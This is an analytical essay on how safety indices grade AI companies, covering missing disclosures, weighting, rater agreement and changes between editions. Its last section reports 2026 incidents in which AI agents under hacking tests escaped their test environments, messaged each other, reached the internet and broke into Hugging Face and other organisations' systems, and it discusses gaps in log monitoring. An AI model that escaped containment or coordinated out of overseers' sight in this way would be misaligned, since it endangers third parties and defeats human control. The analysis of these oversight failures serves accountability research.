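| Report the range | 40% to 80% | 50% to 60% | Undecided |

Counting silence as zero assumes that A meets none of its four undocumented indicators. This is simple, and it gives A a reason to publish its good practices. But the score depends heavily on documentation, so it will understate the practices of any company that does more than it documents.

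Leaving out undocumented indicators assumes that the company would do about as well on them as on the rest. That would be reasonable if the gaps were accidental, for instance because an outside laboratory ran out of time before testing A's model, but it is a poor assumption when the company decides what to publish. If Company B withdrew its statements about the four indicators it fails, its score would rise from 56% to 100%, because only the five it meets would still count. Under the zero rule, its score would stay at 50%.

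An assessor can also drop an indicator for every company, as the Future of Life Institute does with spending on weight security. This treats all companies alike but leaves the index with no information about that practice.

Estimation requires an explicit guess. If *q* is the share of undocumented indicators that a company actually meets, and *q* is the same for both companies, their scores are:

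A = (4 + 4*q*) / 10

B = (5 + *q*) / 10

A and B score the same when *q* is one third. An assessor should rank A higher if she thinks companies meet more than a third of the indicators they say nothing about, and B higher if she thinks they meet fewer. Assessors who disagree about the ranking can now argue about *q*, which is more useful than arguing about the final scores.

Sometimes an assessor can use older information to estimate a missing answer. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it had used for training, but Wan and colleagues found no such figures from it in 2025. The old figures might support a rough estimate of the new ones if the company's methods and model sizes had changed little. The assessor should mark any such number as her own estimate, because readers will otherwise take it for a disclosure by the company.

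### Why silence might reveal bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate papers that buyers should be able to infer a seller's quality even when the seller discloses nothing. Suppose that five companies score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points on security, and that each can prove its score at no cost. If customers assume that a silent company has the average score of 3, the companies with 4 and 5 gain by publishing. The remaining three average 2, so the company with 3 publishes as well. The last two average 1.5, so the company with 2 also publishes. Only the worst company has nothing to gain by publishing, so customers can infer that a silent company has 1 point.

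The argument for counting an AI company's silence as zero holds only if the company can prove its claims, publishing has no downside, everyone knows the company has the information, and customers draw the right conclusion from its silence. Each of these conditions can fail.

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when publishing is harmful, companies with middling results may stay silent along with the worst. Suppose each of the five companies loses the equivalent of 1.2 points by publishing, perhaps because attackers or competitors learn something useful. The companies with 5 and 4 points still publish and keep 3.8 and 2.8. The company with 3 would keep only 1.8, less than the silent companies' average of 2, so it stays silent with the two below it. Silence is still a bad sign, because the best two companies have published. But an assessor who assumed every silent company was as bad as the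 worst would underrate two of the three.

In 1985, Ronald Dye considered what happens when outsiders do not know whether a firm has anything to report. A firm with bad results can then stay silent and be mistaken for a firm with no results. If Palantir trains no frontier models, it has an innocent reason for reporting nothing about how it protects them. A company that trains them but has never tested its defences also has no results to report, but failing to test is itself a failure of safety practice, so the assessor should not treat its silence as leniently.

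The audience may also draw the wrong conclusion from a company's silence. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a second player or say nothing, but could not lie. The second player then guessed the number and earned more for an accurate guess, while the first earned more when the guess was high. Players with high numbers showed them, and players with low numbers often kept quiet. When the number was not shown, the guesses were too high on average unless the guessers got repeated feedback about the true numbers.

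People who read safety ratings hardly ever get such feedback, because they seldom learn how well a company actually protects its model weights. They may therefore be too generous to silent companies, as the players were. A column on the economics site VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". A zero in a published table is a crude way to do this, because it draws attention to the silence but may persuade readers that a practice does not exist when the company has merely not described it.

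Some evidence suggests that Grossman and Milgrom's process has not gone far among AI companies. IBM answered six questions in the 2025 transparency index that no other company answered. If customers held the others' silence against them, at least a few competitors should have had a reason to answer too. Wan and colleagues also found that the five companies they scored from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, all ranked in the middle of the index. The researchers suggest that these large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. That would explain why a company might stop publishing while it still had plenty of good news to report.

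### How far silence should move an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, turns these arguments into numbers. Let *π* be the probability, before looking for evidence, that a company has a good practice. Let *g* be the share of companies with the practice that disclose it, and *b* the share of companies without it that appear to disclose it, for example by making a claim nobody can check. If the assessor finds nothing, the probability becomes:

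*P*(good practice, given silence) = *π*(1 − *g*) / [*π*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *π*)(1 − *b*)]

Suppose *π* is 50%, *g* is 40% and *b* is 10%. Out of 200 companies, 100 have the practice and 60 of those stay silent. Of the 100 without it, 90 stay silent. So 60 of the 150 silent companies have the practice, and silence lowers the estimate from 50% to 40%. The table shows the result for other values of *g*, with *π* still at 50% and *b* at 10%.

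| Share of good companies that disclose | Estimate after silence | Estimate after disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 91% |
| 95% | 5% | 90% |
| 40% | 40% | 80% |
| 15% | 49% | 60% |
| 5% | 51% | 33% |

Counting silence as zero is correct only in the top row, where every company with the practice discloses it. Rewards for reporting flaws probably come close to this case, because companies need to advertise them. Insider-threat detection more likely belongs near the fourth row, where silence lowers the estimate by only about one point. In the bottom row, careful companies are more secretive than careless ones, so silence raises the estimate very slightly. That could happen with detailed security procedures, if the companies that take security most seriously also forbid their staff to discuss it.

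The assessor usually has to guess *g* and *b*, but she can limit the guesswork by counting how many companies disclose the practice at all. Call this share *d*. Silence lowers the estimate most if every company that disclosed the practice really has it. In that case the estimate after silence is:

(*π* − *d*) / (1 − *d*)

Excluding Palantir, Wang and colleagues found evidence of an insider-threat programme at one of 15 companies, Anthropic, so *d* is about 7%. An assessor who started at 50% should go no lower than 46% for any of the other 14. Four of the 15 described how they secured their weights, which makes *d* about 27%. Silence on that indicator could lower her estimate from 50% to 32%, so it may be considerably stronger evidence. Fifteen companies are too few to estimate *d* precisely, and she may have good reason to start with a higher probability for a large, experienced company than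 for a start-up. But when almost no companies disclose a practice, one company's silence can be only weak evidence that it lacks the practice.

She should also avoid counting one silence several times. Adobe said nothing relevant on any of the three indicators for weight security. If each silence were separate evidence as strong as in the first example, an estimate of 50% would fall to 40%, then 31%, then 23%. But a single instruction from a company's lawyers never to discuss security would produce all three silences. The second and third would then add no evidence, and the estimate should stay at 40%. The right figure is probably between 23% and 40%.

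An assessor can infer more from a company's silence when somebody has asked for the information, as the Future of Life Institute does in its survey, because the company can no longer have overlooked the question. Before that, silence may mean little. Wan and colleagues report that every company assessed in both of the first two editions of the transparency index published something new once the index's researchers asked developers for reports. Some of the zeros in the first edition were therefore for information that companies were able and willing to disclose.

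### Ranges for readers who reject the assumptions

Nobody knows *g* or *b*, and 50% is arguably an arbitrary place to start. The economist Charles Manski developed an approach for such cases. He first works out what the data imply without any assumption about the missing part, then adds assumptions one at a time so that readers can see what each contributes. He warns that stronger assumptions make conclusions sharper but less credible.

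For a score made of yes-or-no indicators this is easy. If a company meets *m* of *n* indicators and the assessor has no evidence on *u* of them, the true score lies between:

*m* / *n* and (*m* + *u*) / *n*

The width of the range, *u* / *n*, is the share of indicators without evidence. It is 40 points for company A in the earlier example and 10 for company B. B's range lies inside A's, so the evidence alone does not show which company is better. An assessor could safely rank one company above another only if the first company's lowest possible score were higher than the second's highest.

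She can narrow the ranges with an assumption that most readers would accept, such as that a company does no better on undisclosed indicators than on those it documents. A met two thirds of its documented indicators, so its highest possible score falls from 80% to 67%. B's falls from 60% to 56%. The ranges still overlap, but a reader who accepts the assumption can conclude that A is probably not as good as a score of 80% would suggest. The assumption would be wrong for a company that keeps its best security measures secret.

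Ranges can be too wide to be useful. If an assessor treated every zero for weight security in the White House study as a missing answer, Adobe, IBM and Cohere would each have a range of 0% to 100%. Those ranges accurately reflect what the documents prove, but they don't help anyone choose between the three companies.

The assessor can do better by separating missing answers from negative ones. Wang and colleagues report, for example, that Apple pays outsiders to find flaws in its computing systems but not in its AI systems. This is evidence that the practice is absent, so the zero should stay. If assessors coded each practice as present, absent, unknown or not applicable from the start, other people could choose how to score each code without repeating the research.

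### Accountability or estimation

An assessor who wants to hold companies to account should give a score of zero for undisclosed information if the company promised to publish it or could do so safely. She should label that score "no public evidence" and leave out indicators that do not apply. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows the facts and can correct its score by publishing them. Wang and colleagues recommend including a duty to disclose in future promises, for instance by requiring a public report after six months. A company that did not report would then have broken its promise, regardless of its practices.

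An assessor who wants to estimate what a company does should score an undisclosed practice as zero only if she has evidence that it is absent. Otherwise, she should start from how common the practice probably is, adjust for the company's silence based on how often good companies disclose the practice, and publish a range with her estimate. For either purpose, leaving out an indicator is suitable only when the missing information is unrelated to the company's conduct.

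Scoring for accountability and estimating what a company actually does can produce very different entries for the same company. IBM sells insider-threat detection services to clients but does not clearly say that it uses them for its own models, so it would get a zero for accountability. An estimate of the probability that it does use them, starting at 50%, would still be at least 46% after accounting for the lack of clear disclosure, and IBM's experience in selling the service is a reason to go higher.

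## Combining the scores and testing how stable the grade is

An assessor still has to turn dozens of entries into one grade, however she fills the empty cells. The Future of Life Institute leaves most of this work to its reviewers. Its staff sort the evidence on 37 indicators into six domains and send it to seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance initiative at Oxford. The institute matches domains to expertise, so not every reviewer grades every domain. For each domain they grade, reviewers give each company a single letter grade and decide how much each indicator counts.

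The Future of Life Institute's grading sheets define each letter grade in absolute terms, so every company could in principle get an A. In governance, an A requires clear, enforceable accountability at all levels, a C requires basic mechanisms that may be unclear or inconsistent, and an F means the company has no credible accountability framework. The institute converts the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores. It keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

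These are the results for summer 2026:

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
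| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F (0.33) |

One passage in the institute's text lists OpenAI's grade as a C+, but the scorecard and Axios both list a C, which fits its score of 2.28 because a C+ starts at 2.3. OpenAI scored 2.31 in the winter edition and got a C+, so a drop of 0.03 points lowered its grade. Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07 points, but its grade stayed at C.

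Letting reviewers choose the weights helps when the evidence doesn't fit the list of indicators. For example, they could lower Meta's grade for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, no matter how many points its written policy deserved. But two reviewers who agree on all the facts may still grade differently because they care about different indicators, and outsiders cannot tell when this has happened. The institute acknowledges a tension between expert discretion and consistent grades.

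Each of the six domains has a fixed weight of one sixth of the overall score, so the ten indicators for information sharing together count as much as the four for existential safety. If reviewers weighted indicators equally within each domain, one existential safety indicator would be worth 1/24 of the overall score and one information-sharing indicator 1/60.

### Fixed weights and simple counts

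Stelling and colleagues publish a weight for each of their 65 criteria, so anyone can change the weights and recalculate the scores. They give Meta 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%. Each of the four dimensions counts for 25% of the total. Google DeepMind scores higher on treating risks (27% to 20%), and Meta scores higher on the other three. If treating risks counted for more than about 32% and the other three shared the rest equally, Google DeepMind would be ahead. A reader who thinks safeguards matter more than paperwork about risk could reasonably choose such a weight.

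The Foundation Model Transparency Index awards one point per question, which lets readers trace a low score to particular gaps. Stanford CRFM reports, for example, that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Readers can't trace a Future of Life Institute grade this way, because its reviewers don't score individual indicators.

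Readers can at least vary the weights of the institute's six domains. OpenAI's letter grade is at least as high as Google DeepMind's in all six, so no weighting of the published letters would put Google DeepMind ahead. Alibaba Cloud does better than Meta only on current harms, and that domain would have to count for about 39% of the total before Meta lost its lead. The order further down depends more on the weights. Based on the letters, xAI would overtake Z.ai if current harms counted for less than about a tenth of the total instead of a sixth.

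### When a strength offsets a fatal weakness

An average lets a company make up for failure in one domain with success in another. Suppose a company gets an A in five of six domains and an F in risk assessment because it never tests its models for dangerous abilities. Its average is 20 / 6 = 3.33, a B+. A company with a B- in every domain averages 2.7, even though it does test its models.

An assessor who finds this unacceptable can use the lowest domain score as the overall score. A gentler alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the six domain scores and takes the sixth root:

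(*d*₁ × *d*₂ × *d*₃ × *d*₄ × *d*₅ × *d*₆)^(1/6)

It penalises uneven results, and a single zero makes the whole score zero. The table applies all three rules to the published letters.

| Company | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Lowest domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.45 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.05 | 1.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 1.87 | 1.0 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Other five companies | 0.12 to 0.68 | 0 | 0 |

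The lowest-domain rule puts Anthropic level with OpenAI, because the lowest grade for each is a D+ in existential safety. Meta drops to Mistral's level, although Meta has one F and Mistral has five. The geometric mean also lowers Meta to Mistral's level, but only because an F is worth zero. If an F were worth 0.5, Meta would get 1.05 and Mistral 0.53.

The best rule for combining scores depends on whether one practice can replace another. A company that tests its models poorly might still be fairly safe if it applied its strictest safeguards to all of them, so averaging suits that case. But good testing achieves little if nobody has the authority to stop a release when testing reveals a danger, so the weakest practice should count for more there. Stelling and colleagues treat some criteria as full substitutes and take the higher score. For example, a company can get full credit for evaluation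 either by doing it well itself or by having outsiders do it well.

The lowest-domain rule also makes the grade depend entirely on one domain's score. For most of these companies that domain is existential safety, where reviewers judge plans for systems that do not yet exist. A forecaster interested in the theft of model weights would learn little from a grade based on those judgments. She would do better to look at the relevant domain and set a minimum only for practices whose absence would make the others useless.

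### The hundredth of a point between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud

The Future of Life Institute puts Z.ai fifth with 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud sixth with 0.87. Their published letters suggest the opposite order. The two companies have the same letter in five domains, and in governance Alibaba Cloud has a D- and Z.ai an F. Converting the letters into numbers gives:

Z.ai = (0 + 1.7 + 0.7 + 0 + 0 + 1.0) / 6 = 0.57

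Alibaba Cloud = (0 + 1.7 + 0.7 + 0 + 0.7 + 1.0) / 6 = 0.68

Rounding could explain this without any mistake by the institute. All nine published scores are higher than the average of the company's letters, which suggests that the institute rounds each domain score down to a letter. It clearly rounds the overall grades down. For example, xAI gets an F for a score of 0.65, which is much closer to a D- (0.7). If domains work the same way, an F can be anything from 0 to just under 0.7, and a C- anything from 1.7 to just under 2.0. Z.ai's true average could then lie between 0.57 and 1.07, and Alibaba Cloud's between 0.68 and 1.12. Both published scores fall within these ranges, but the ranges overlap, so readers cannot tell from the letters which company scored higher.

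One reviewer could easily have decided the 0.01 gap between Z.ai in fifth place and Alibaba Cloud in sixth. Suppose four reviewers graded a domain. If one of them had given Alibaba Cloud a D instead of a D-, its domain average would have risen by 0.3 / 4 = 0.075 and its overall score by 0.0125, which is more than the gap. The two companies are therefore tied, and the scores don't support a newspaper report that Z.ai is safer. Google DeepMind, by contrast, would need more than 20 such changes to catch OpenAI.

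### Do the raters agree?

A published average is more trustworthy if the people behind it gave similar grades. The simplest measure is the percentage of scores on which two raters agree, but raters can agree often by chance, especially when most answers are the same. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p* is the observed agreement and *c* the agreement expected by chance, then:

kappa = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

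Suppose two assessors each check the same 50 indicators. Both say yes to five and no to 35, and they disagree on the other ten, with each saying yes to five of them. They agree 80% of the time. Since each says yes to 20% of the indicators, they would both say yes by chance 4% of the time and both say no 64% of the time, so *c* is 68%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.38. If each had said yes to half of the indicators, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. So high agreement is less impressive for a subject like weight security, where most companies get a zero.

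The published agreement rates for two of the main assessments allow rough estimates of kappa. If both scorers awarded points about as often as the final scores imply, kappa is about 0.78 for the 2025 transparency index, which had 89.4% agreement, and about 0.51 for the White House commitments study, which had 75.6%. This large difference probably reflects the vague wording of the commitments.

Letter grades need a different measure, since a B and a C are closer than an A and an F. Krippendorff's alpha accounts for the size of each disagreement. It also works with more than two raters and with missing grades, so it would suit a panel where not everyone grades every domain. Alpha is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Suppose two reviewers give four companies B and C, C and C, D and F, and F and F. The average squared difference within these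 pairs is 0.5. Across all possible pairs of the eight grades it is 2.71, so alpha is 1 − 0.5 / 2.71, or 0.82. Klaus Krippendorff recommended relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions from data between 0.67 and 0.8.

Mushkani publishes agreement figures too, but Stelling and colleagues do not. Outsiders cannot calculate them for the Future of Life Institute's grades, because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. Confidentiality may help reviewers grade frankly, but the institute could still publish alpha for each domain, or the highest and lowest grade, without naming anyone.

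Mistral's overall score of 0.33 shows some of the disagreement between reviewers. If the institute rounds down, Mistral's D- for information sharing is worth less than 1.0 and adds less than 0.17 to the overall score. The rest must come from the five domains where its published grade is an F, so at least one reviewer gave it a passing grade in one of them. The institute also reports that reviewers disagreed on governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral.

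Differences in reviewers' strictness can also distort comparisons between domains. If the reviewers who grade existential safety are harsher than those who grade information sharing, every company will look worse at existential safety. The ranking of companies would hardly change, but the institute's finding that existential safety is the industry's weakest domain might partly result from the reviewers' strictness. The written grading scales reduce this problem but can't remove it, since reviewers may disagree about what counts as "credible".

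### Do the assessments agree?

Five companies appear both in Stelling and colleagues' study and in the 2026 AI Safety Index. Both put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last of the five, but they disagree about whether Meta or Google DeepMind comes third. Spearman's rank correlation expresses this as a number between −1 for opposite orders and 1 for identical ones. If *D* is the sum of the squared differences in rank and *n* the number of companies, it is:

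1 − 6*D* / [*n*(*n*² − 1)] = 1 − 12 / 120 = 0.9

Five companies can be ranked in 120 orders, and only five of those would have a correlation of 0.9 or more with a given ranking. Two unrelated rankings would therefore agree this closely about 4% of the time.

These rankings are related because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence for the safety frameworks domain. The overlap does not fully explain the result, since averaging the letter grades for the other five domains gives the same order and the same correlation. Within the safety frameworks domain, the institute's panel gives Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, so people using SaferAI's indicators ranked the two companies in a different order from SaferAI's own researchers. The frameworks had changed between the two assessments, but Meta's new one was more detailed than its old one.

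Stelling and colleagues rated Meta above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments to model how harm could occur and to monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary". Stein-Perlman also counted conduct outside the frameworks and put Google DeepMind far ahead, so a forecaster should not treat Meta's one-point lead as evidence that it is safer.

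A more worrying result is that the institute's 2026 scores have a rank correlation of 0.79 with the 2025 scores from the transparency index, which covers eight of the nine companies and measures only disclosure. This could be because open companies are also safer, or because the institute's reviewers give better grades to companies that supply more to read. The pattern remains when the information sharing domain is removed, because the letter grades in the other domains put the eight companies in the same order.

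### Do the editions agree?

The AI Safety Index has had four editions. The United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert* gives several grades from the first edition, in December 2024: C for Anthropic, D+ for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, D- for xAI and F for Meta. The Future of Life Institute has published the following scores for the later editions.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
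|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |

Between winter and summer 2026, the scores of the top three companies changed by 0.04 on average, and those of the other five by 0.33. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in one edition and then fell most of the way back. Safety practices seldom improve and then worsen that fast, though some of these changes may reflect real events.

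A stable total can also hide changes in the domain grades. Anthropic's total score fell by only 0.01 between the last two editions, yet its letter grade changed in all six domains. Risk assessment fell from a B to a C+ and information sharing from an A- to a B+, while the other four rose.

The largest change in rank was xAI's fall from fourth to seventh, and its overall grade went from a D to an F. xAI did not return the survey for this edition, for the first time since the original one. The missing answers are an obvious possible cause, because xAI lost most in governance and information sharing. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, as do almost half of the survey's questions, and returning the survey is itself an indicator for information sharing. The Future of Life Institute's winter grades allow a comparison between xAI and other companies near the bottom.

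| Company | Governance | Information sharing | Returned the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | D to F | C to D | No |
| Z.ai | D to F | C- to D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | D to F | C- to D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D+ to D- | D+ to D | No |

Across the two domains, xAI lost 2.0 grade points. Z.ai lost 1.7 although it returned the survey, so the missing survey probably explains only a small part of xAI's fall. However, Z.ai reported no changes since the previous year and skipped the questions on whistleblowing, so its reply added little on governance.

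The documents don't explain the rest very well. The institute's evidence on how companies treat internal critics contains nothing new about xAI since the winter edition and records no incidents for Z.ai or DeepSeek. Yet all three dropped from a D to an F in governance, while Anthropic's and Meta's governance grades rose slightly. Reviewers may have become less willing to pass companies that publish little. Trager also joined the panel for this edition. The documents offer clearer reasons in risk assessment, such as xAI's lack of data on whether its models can do AI research, but xAI fell only from a D to a D- there.

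A forecaster should therefore be careful about reading xAI's F as evidence that the company became more dangerous in the first half of 2026. She should probably treat differences of less than about a third of a grade point among the lower-ranked companies as ties, whether between two companies or two editions. By that standard, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI are tied. Smaller differences among the top three can still be meaningful, because those scores have recently been steadier.

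### Assessors with a stake in the result

SaferAI grades twelve frameworks and, as Stelling and colleagues disclose in footnotes, contributed to one of them, that of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42. G42 came third overall with 24% because of its governance score of 38%, which is second only to Anthropic's 49%. It would come fifth on the average of the other three dimensions.

This could be favouritism, but even without it, a company that takes advice from people with a detailed idea of a good framework will probably write one that matches their idea. In that case, the score would be accurate by SaferAI's criteria, but it would be weaker evidence of how G42 behaves than the same score would be for a company that had never met its assessors. Readers can check the quotations and reasoning behind each of G42's scores. SaferAI could offer more reassurance by asking someone outside the organisation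 to score G42 without seeing SaferAI's results.

The Future of Life Institute has a stake in two of its own indicators for information sharing. One gives credit for returning its survey, and the other for endorsing the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which calls for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), which announced the winter edition on the institute's behalf, mentions that Z.ai's chief executive had signed the statement. The institute's website lists the statement among its own projects, but the indicator's description calls it an open letter with a broad coalition of supporters and does not mention the institute's role.

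The Future of Life Institute argues that survey answers add information the public would not otherwise have. It also argues that an endorsement publicly commits a company to restraint and puts global safety ahead of competition, especially if the company's leaders sign. The argument for endorsements will convince people who already favour a ban. But a company could take many precautions and still believe that careful developers should reach superintelligence first. In that case, the indicator would measure the company's disagreement with the institute rather than carelessness.

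With equal weights inside the domain, the difference between an A and an F on one of these indicators is worth 4 / 60, or about 0.07 points overall, so the two together are worth at most about 0.13. Z.ai returned the survey and is the only one of the nine companies whose leadership has endorsed the statement, while Alibaba Cloud did neither. The two indicators could therefore more than account for Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud, but they could not explain why Anthropic is far ahead of xAI. The institute could show their actual effect by publishing the scores with and without them.

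The institute's wider interests are harder to separate from the grades. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, and it also grades companies on how they engage with such regulation. An organisation that campaigns for binding rules has some incentive to conclude that voluntary ones are failing. The institute limits this influence by leaving the grades to outside experts, selected partly for their lack of conflicts of interest. But its staff choose those experts, the indicators and the evidence.

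Some reviewers also hold strong public views. David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, called the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous", and Sneha Revanur leads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. Such views don't make their grades wrong, and people who study these companies closely may have good reasons for them. The institute accepts that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements, and readers could assess how much if it published the spread of grades in each domain.

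### Estimating a hidden trait

Political scientists who measure democracy or corruption cannot observe them directly either. They often use latent-variable models, which treat each score as an imperfect measurement of a hidden trait and estimate both the trait and the likely error.

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, asks several experts the same questions about each country. Its model assumes that each expert perceives a country's true level with some error and then picks a category according to a personal standard. A strict expert needs to see more freedom before choosing "mostly free". Some experts rate more than one country, and many also rate the same short descriptions of imaginary countries, which helps V-Dem's researchers distinguish a strict expert from an unfree country. The model also gives less weight to experts whose answers seem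 unreliable. V-Dem publishes a range around each estimate.

The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators have long used a related model to combine existing ratings from many organisations. For each country, the score from one source is:

*y* = *a* + *b*(*g* + *e*)

Here *g* is the hidden quality of governance, *e* is the source's error, and *a* and *b* convert between the source's scale and a common one. On the common scale the average country has a *g* of 0 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely countries differ, is 1. If *s*² is the variance of a source's error, the remaining uncertainty about *g* has a standard deviation of:

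1 / √(1 + sum of 1/*s*² over all sources)

Suppose three assessments put an AI company 1.0, 0.4 and 0.1 standard deviations above average, and each has an error variance of 1. Their plain average is 0.5. The model gives each assessment a weight of a quarter and gives the remaining quarter to the starting assumption that the company is average, so its estimate is 0.375. The uncertainty in that estimate is 1 / √4 = 0.5, which gives a 90% range from about −0.45 to 1.20. One standard deviation in the 2026 AI Safety Index is about 0.8 grade points, so the range would extend roughly two thirds of a grade point above and below the estimate. An assessor could be fairly confident that Anthropic was better than Alibaba Cloud, but not that Meta was better than Alibaba Cloud.

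The error variance in this example is invented, and there is hardly enough data to estimate the real one. The World Bank covers more than 200 countries, while only a handful of AI companies appear in several assessments. With three assessments and five companies, a researcher would have 15 scores to estimate nine numbers about the assessments, plus the hidden trait of each company. She could add assumptions about plausible errors, but the result would then depend mostly on those assumptions.

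The Future of Life Institute has better data in its own files, namely the grades each reviewer gave. If every reviewer had graded every domain, there would be 7 × 9 × 6 = 378 grades for the 2026 edition. The actual number is lower, but it may be enough to estimate how strict each reviewer is and a rough range for each company's score. The institute could improve these estimates by asking all reviewers to grade two or three imaginary companies, as V-Dem does with countries. It could publish the ranges without revealing who gave which grade.

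Even a good model would not solve the problem of companies withholding information. The World Bank's formula assumes that the sources make independent errors, but assessors of AI companies rely on the same documents and miss the same undisclosed facts. Their agreement would make the estimate look more precise than it is, so the model could produce a narrow range around the wrong value.

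## Comparing grades with what later came to light

An incident report, an outside investigator, a court case or a former employee may later reveal what a company was doing when it was graded. Outsiders can then compare the assessors' conclusions at the time they stopped collecting evidence with those facts, and not only with other assessors' opinions.

The person checking a grade should record the grade, the evidence for it and the weaknesses the assessors named, all as they stood on the cut-off date. She should use only later revelations about conditions that already existed on that date. If a company dismisses its security team in August, for example, that doesn't show that its June grade was wrong. For each revelation, she should ask who could have known about the condition at the time and whether any indicator covered it. The index has a gap if no indicator covered the condition, and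 the grade was wrong if one did and the reviewers still gave high marks.

She should also decide in advance what evidence would count for or against the grades. The grades would gain support if investigators looked equally hard at every company and found fewer serious weaknesses at those with higher grades, or if things went wrong mainly where reviewers had given low marks. They would lose support if a practice that earned high marks turned out not to exist, or if a company with an F turned out to be better run than one with a B. It is too late to do this for the events of 2026, and hindsight makes some warnings look clearer than they were.

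### The incidents of summer 2026

The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. From July, the four companies it had graded highest (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) disclosed or confirmed that models being tested had reached outside systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models could hack, with fewer safeguards than it applies to its products. OpenAI wanted the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged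 messages and about 700 of those joined the attack.

The attack came in July, but the problem began before the institute's cut-off. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, and an agent reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team at OpenAI noticed both behaviours in late May. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know what that team's observations meant, and OpenAI restarted the tests. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

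OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The tests used an environment run by a partner, Irregular. Because of a misunderstanding, the environment was connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told the models it was not. The earliest incident dates from April, but Anthropic did not learn of any until late July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents either.

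At the cut-off, some OpenAI staff had seen a warning that was hidden from outsiders, while nobody had seen the problem at Anthropic. A candid survey answer might have revealed the warning at OpenAI, although the institute sent its survey on 20 April, three weeks before the first message. No survey could have revealed Anthropic's problem, because the company did not know about it, and someone would have had to read the test records to find it.

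Reading a few of them would probably not have been enough. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company says it monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of records afterwards. If a reviewer checks a random share *f* of the runs, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the six is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^6

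A 1% sample has a 6% chance of including one, and a 10% sample has a 47% chance. The reviewer would need to check about 32% of the runs for a 90% chance, and would still have to recognise what had happened.

### Which weaknesses the index covered

| Weakness | Who could have known by 3 June | Nearest indicator |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's outside testers finished only after broad internal use | The index's reviewers, from OpenAI's survey reply | Testing by outsiders before release |
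| OpenAI's agents could get out of their test environment | An internal team, from late May | Risk treatment, which covers containment as the safety framework describes it |
| OpenAI did not run its monitors on these tests | OpenAI's staff | Internal monitoring and control |
| Early warnings did not reach the people who needed them | Perhaps the team that saw the behaviour | Risk governance, in part |
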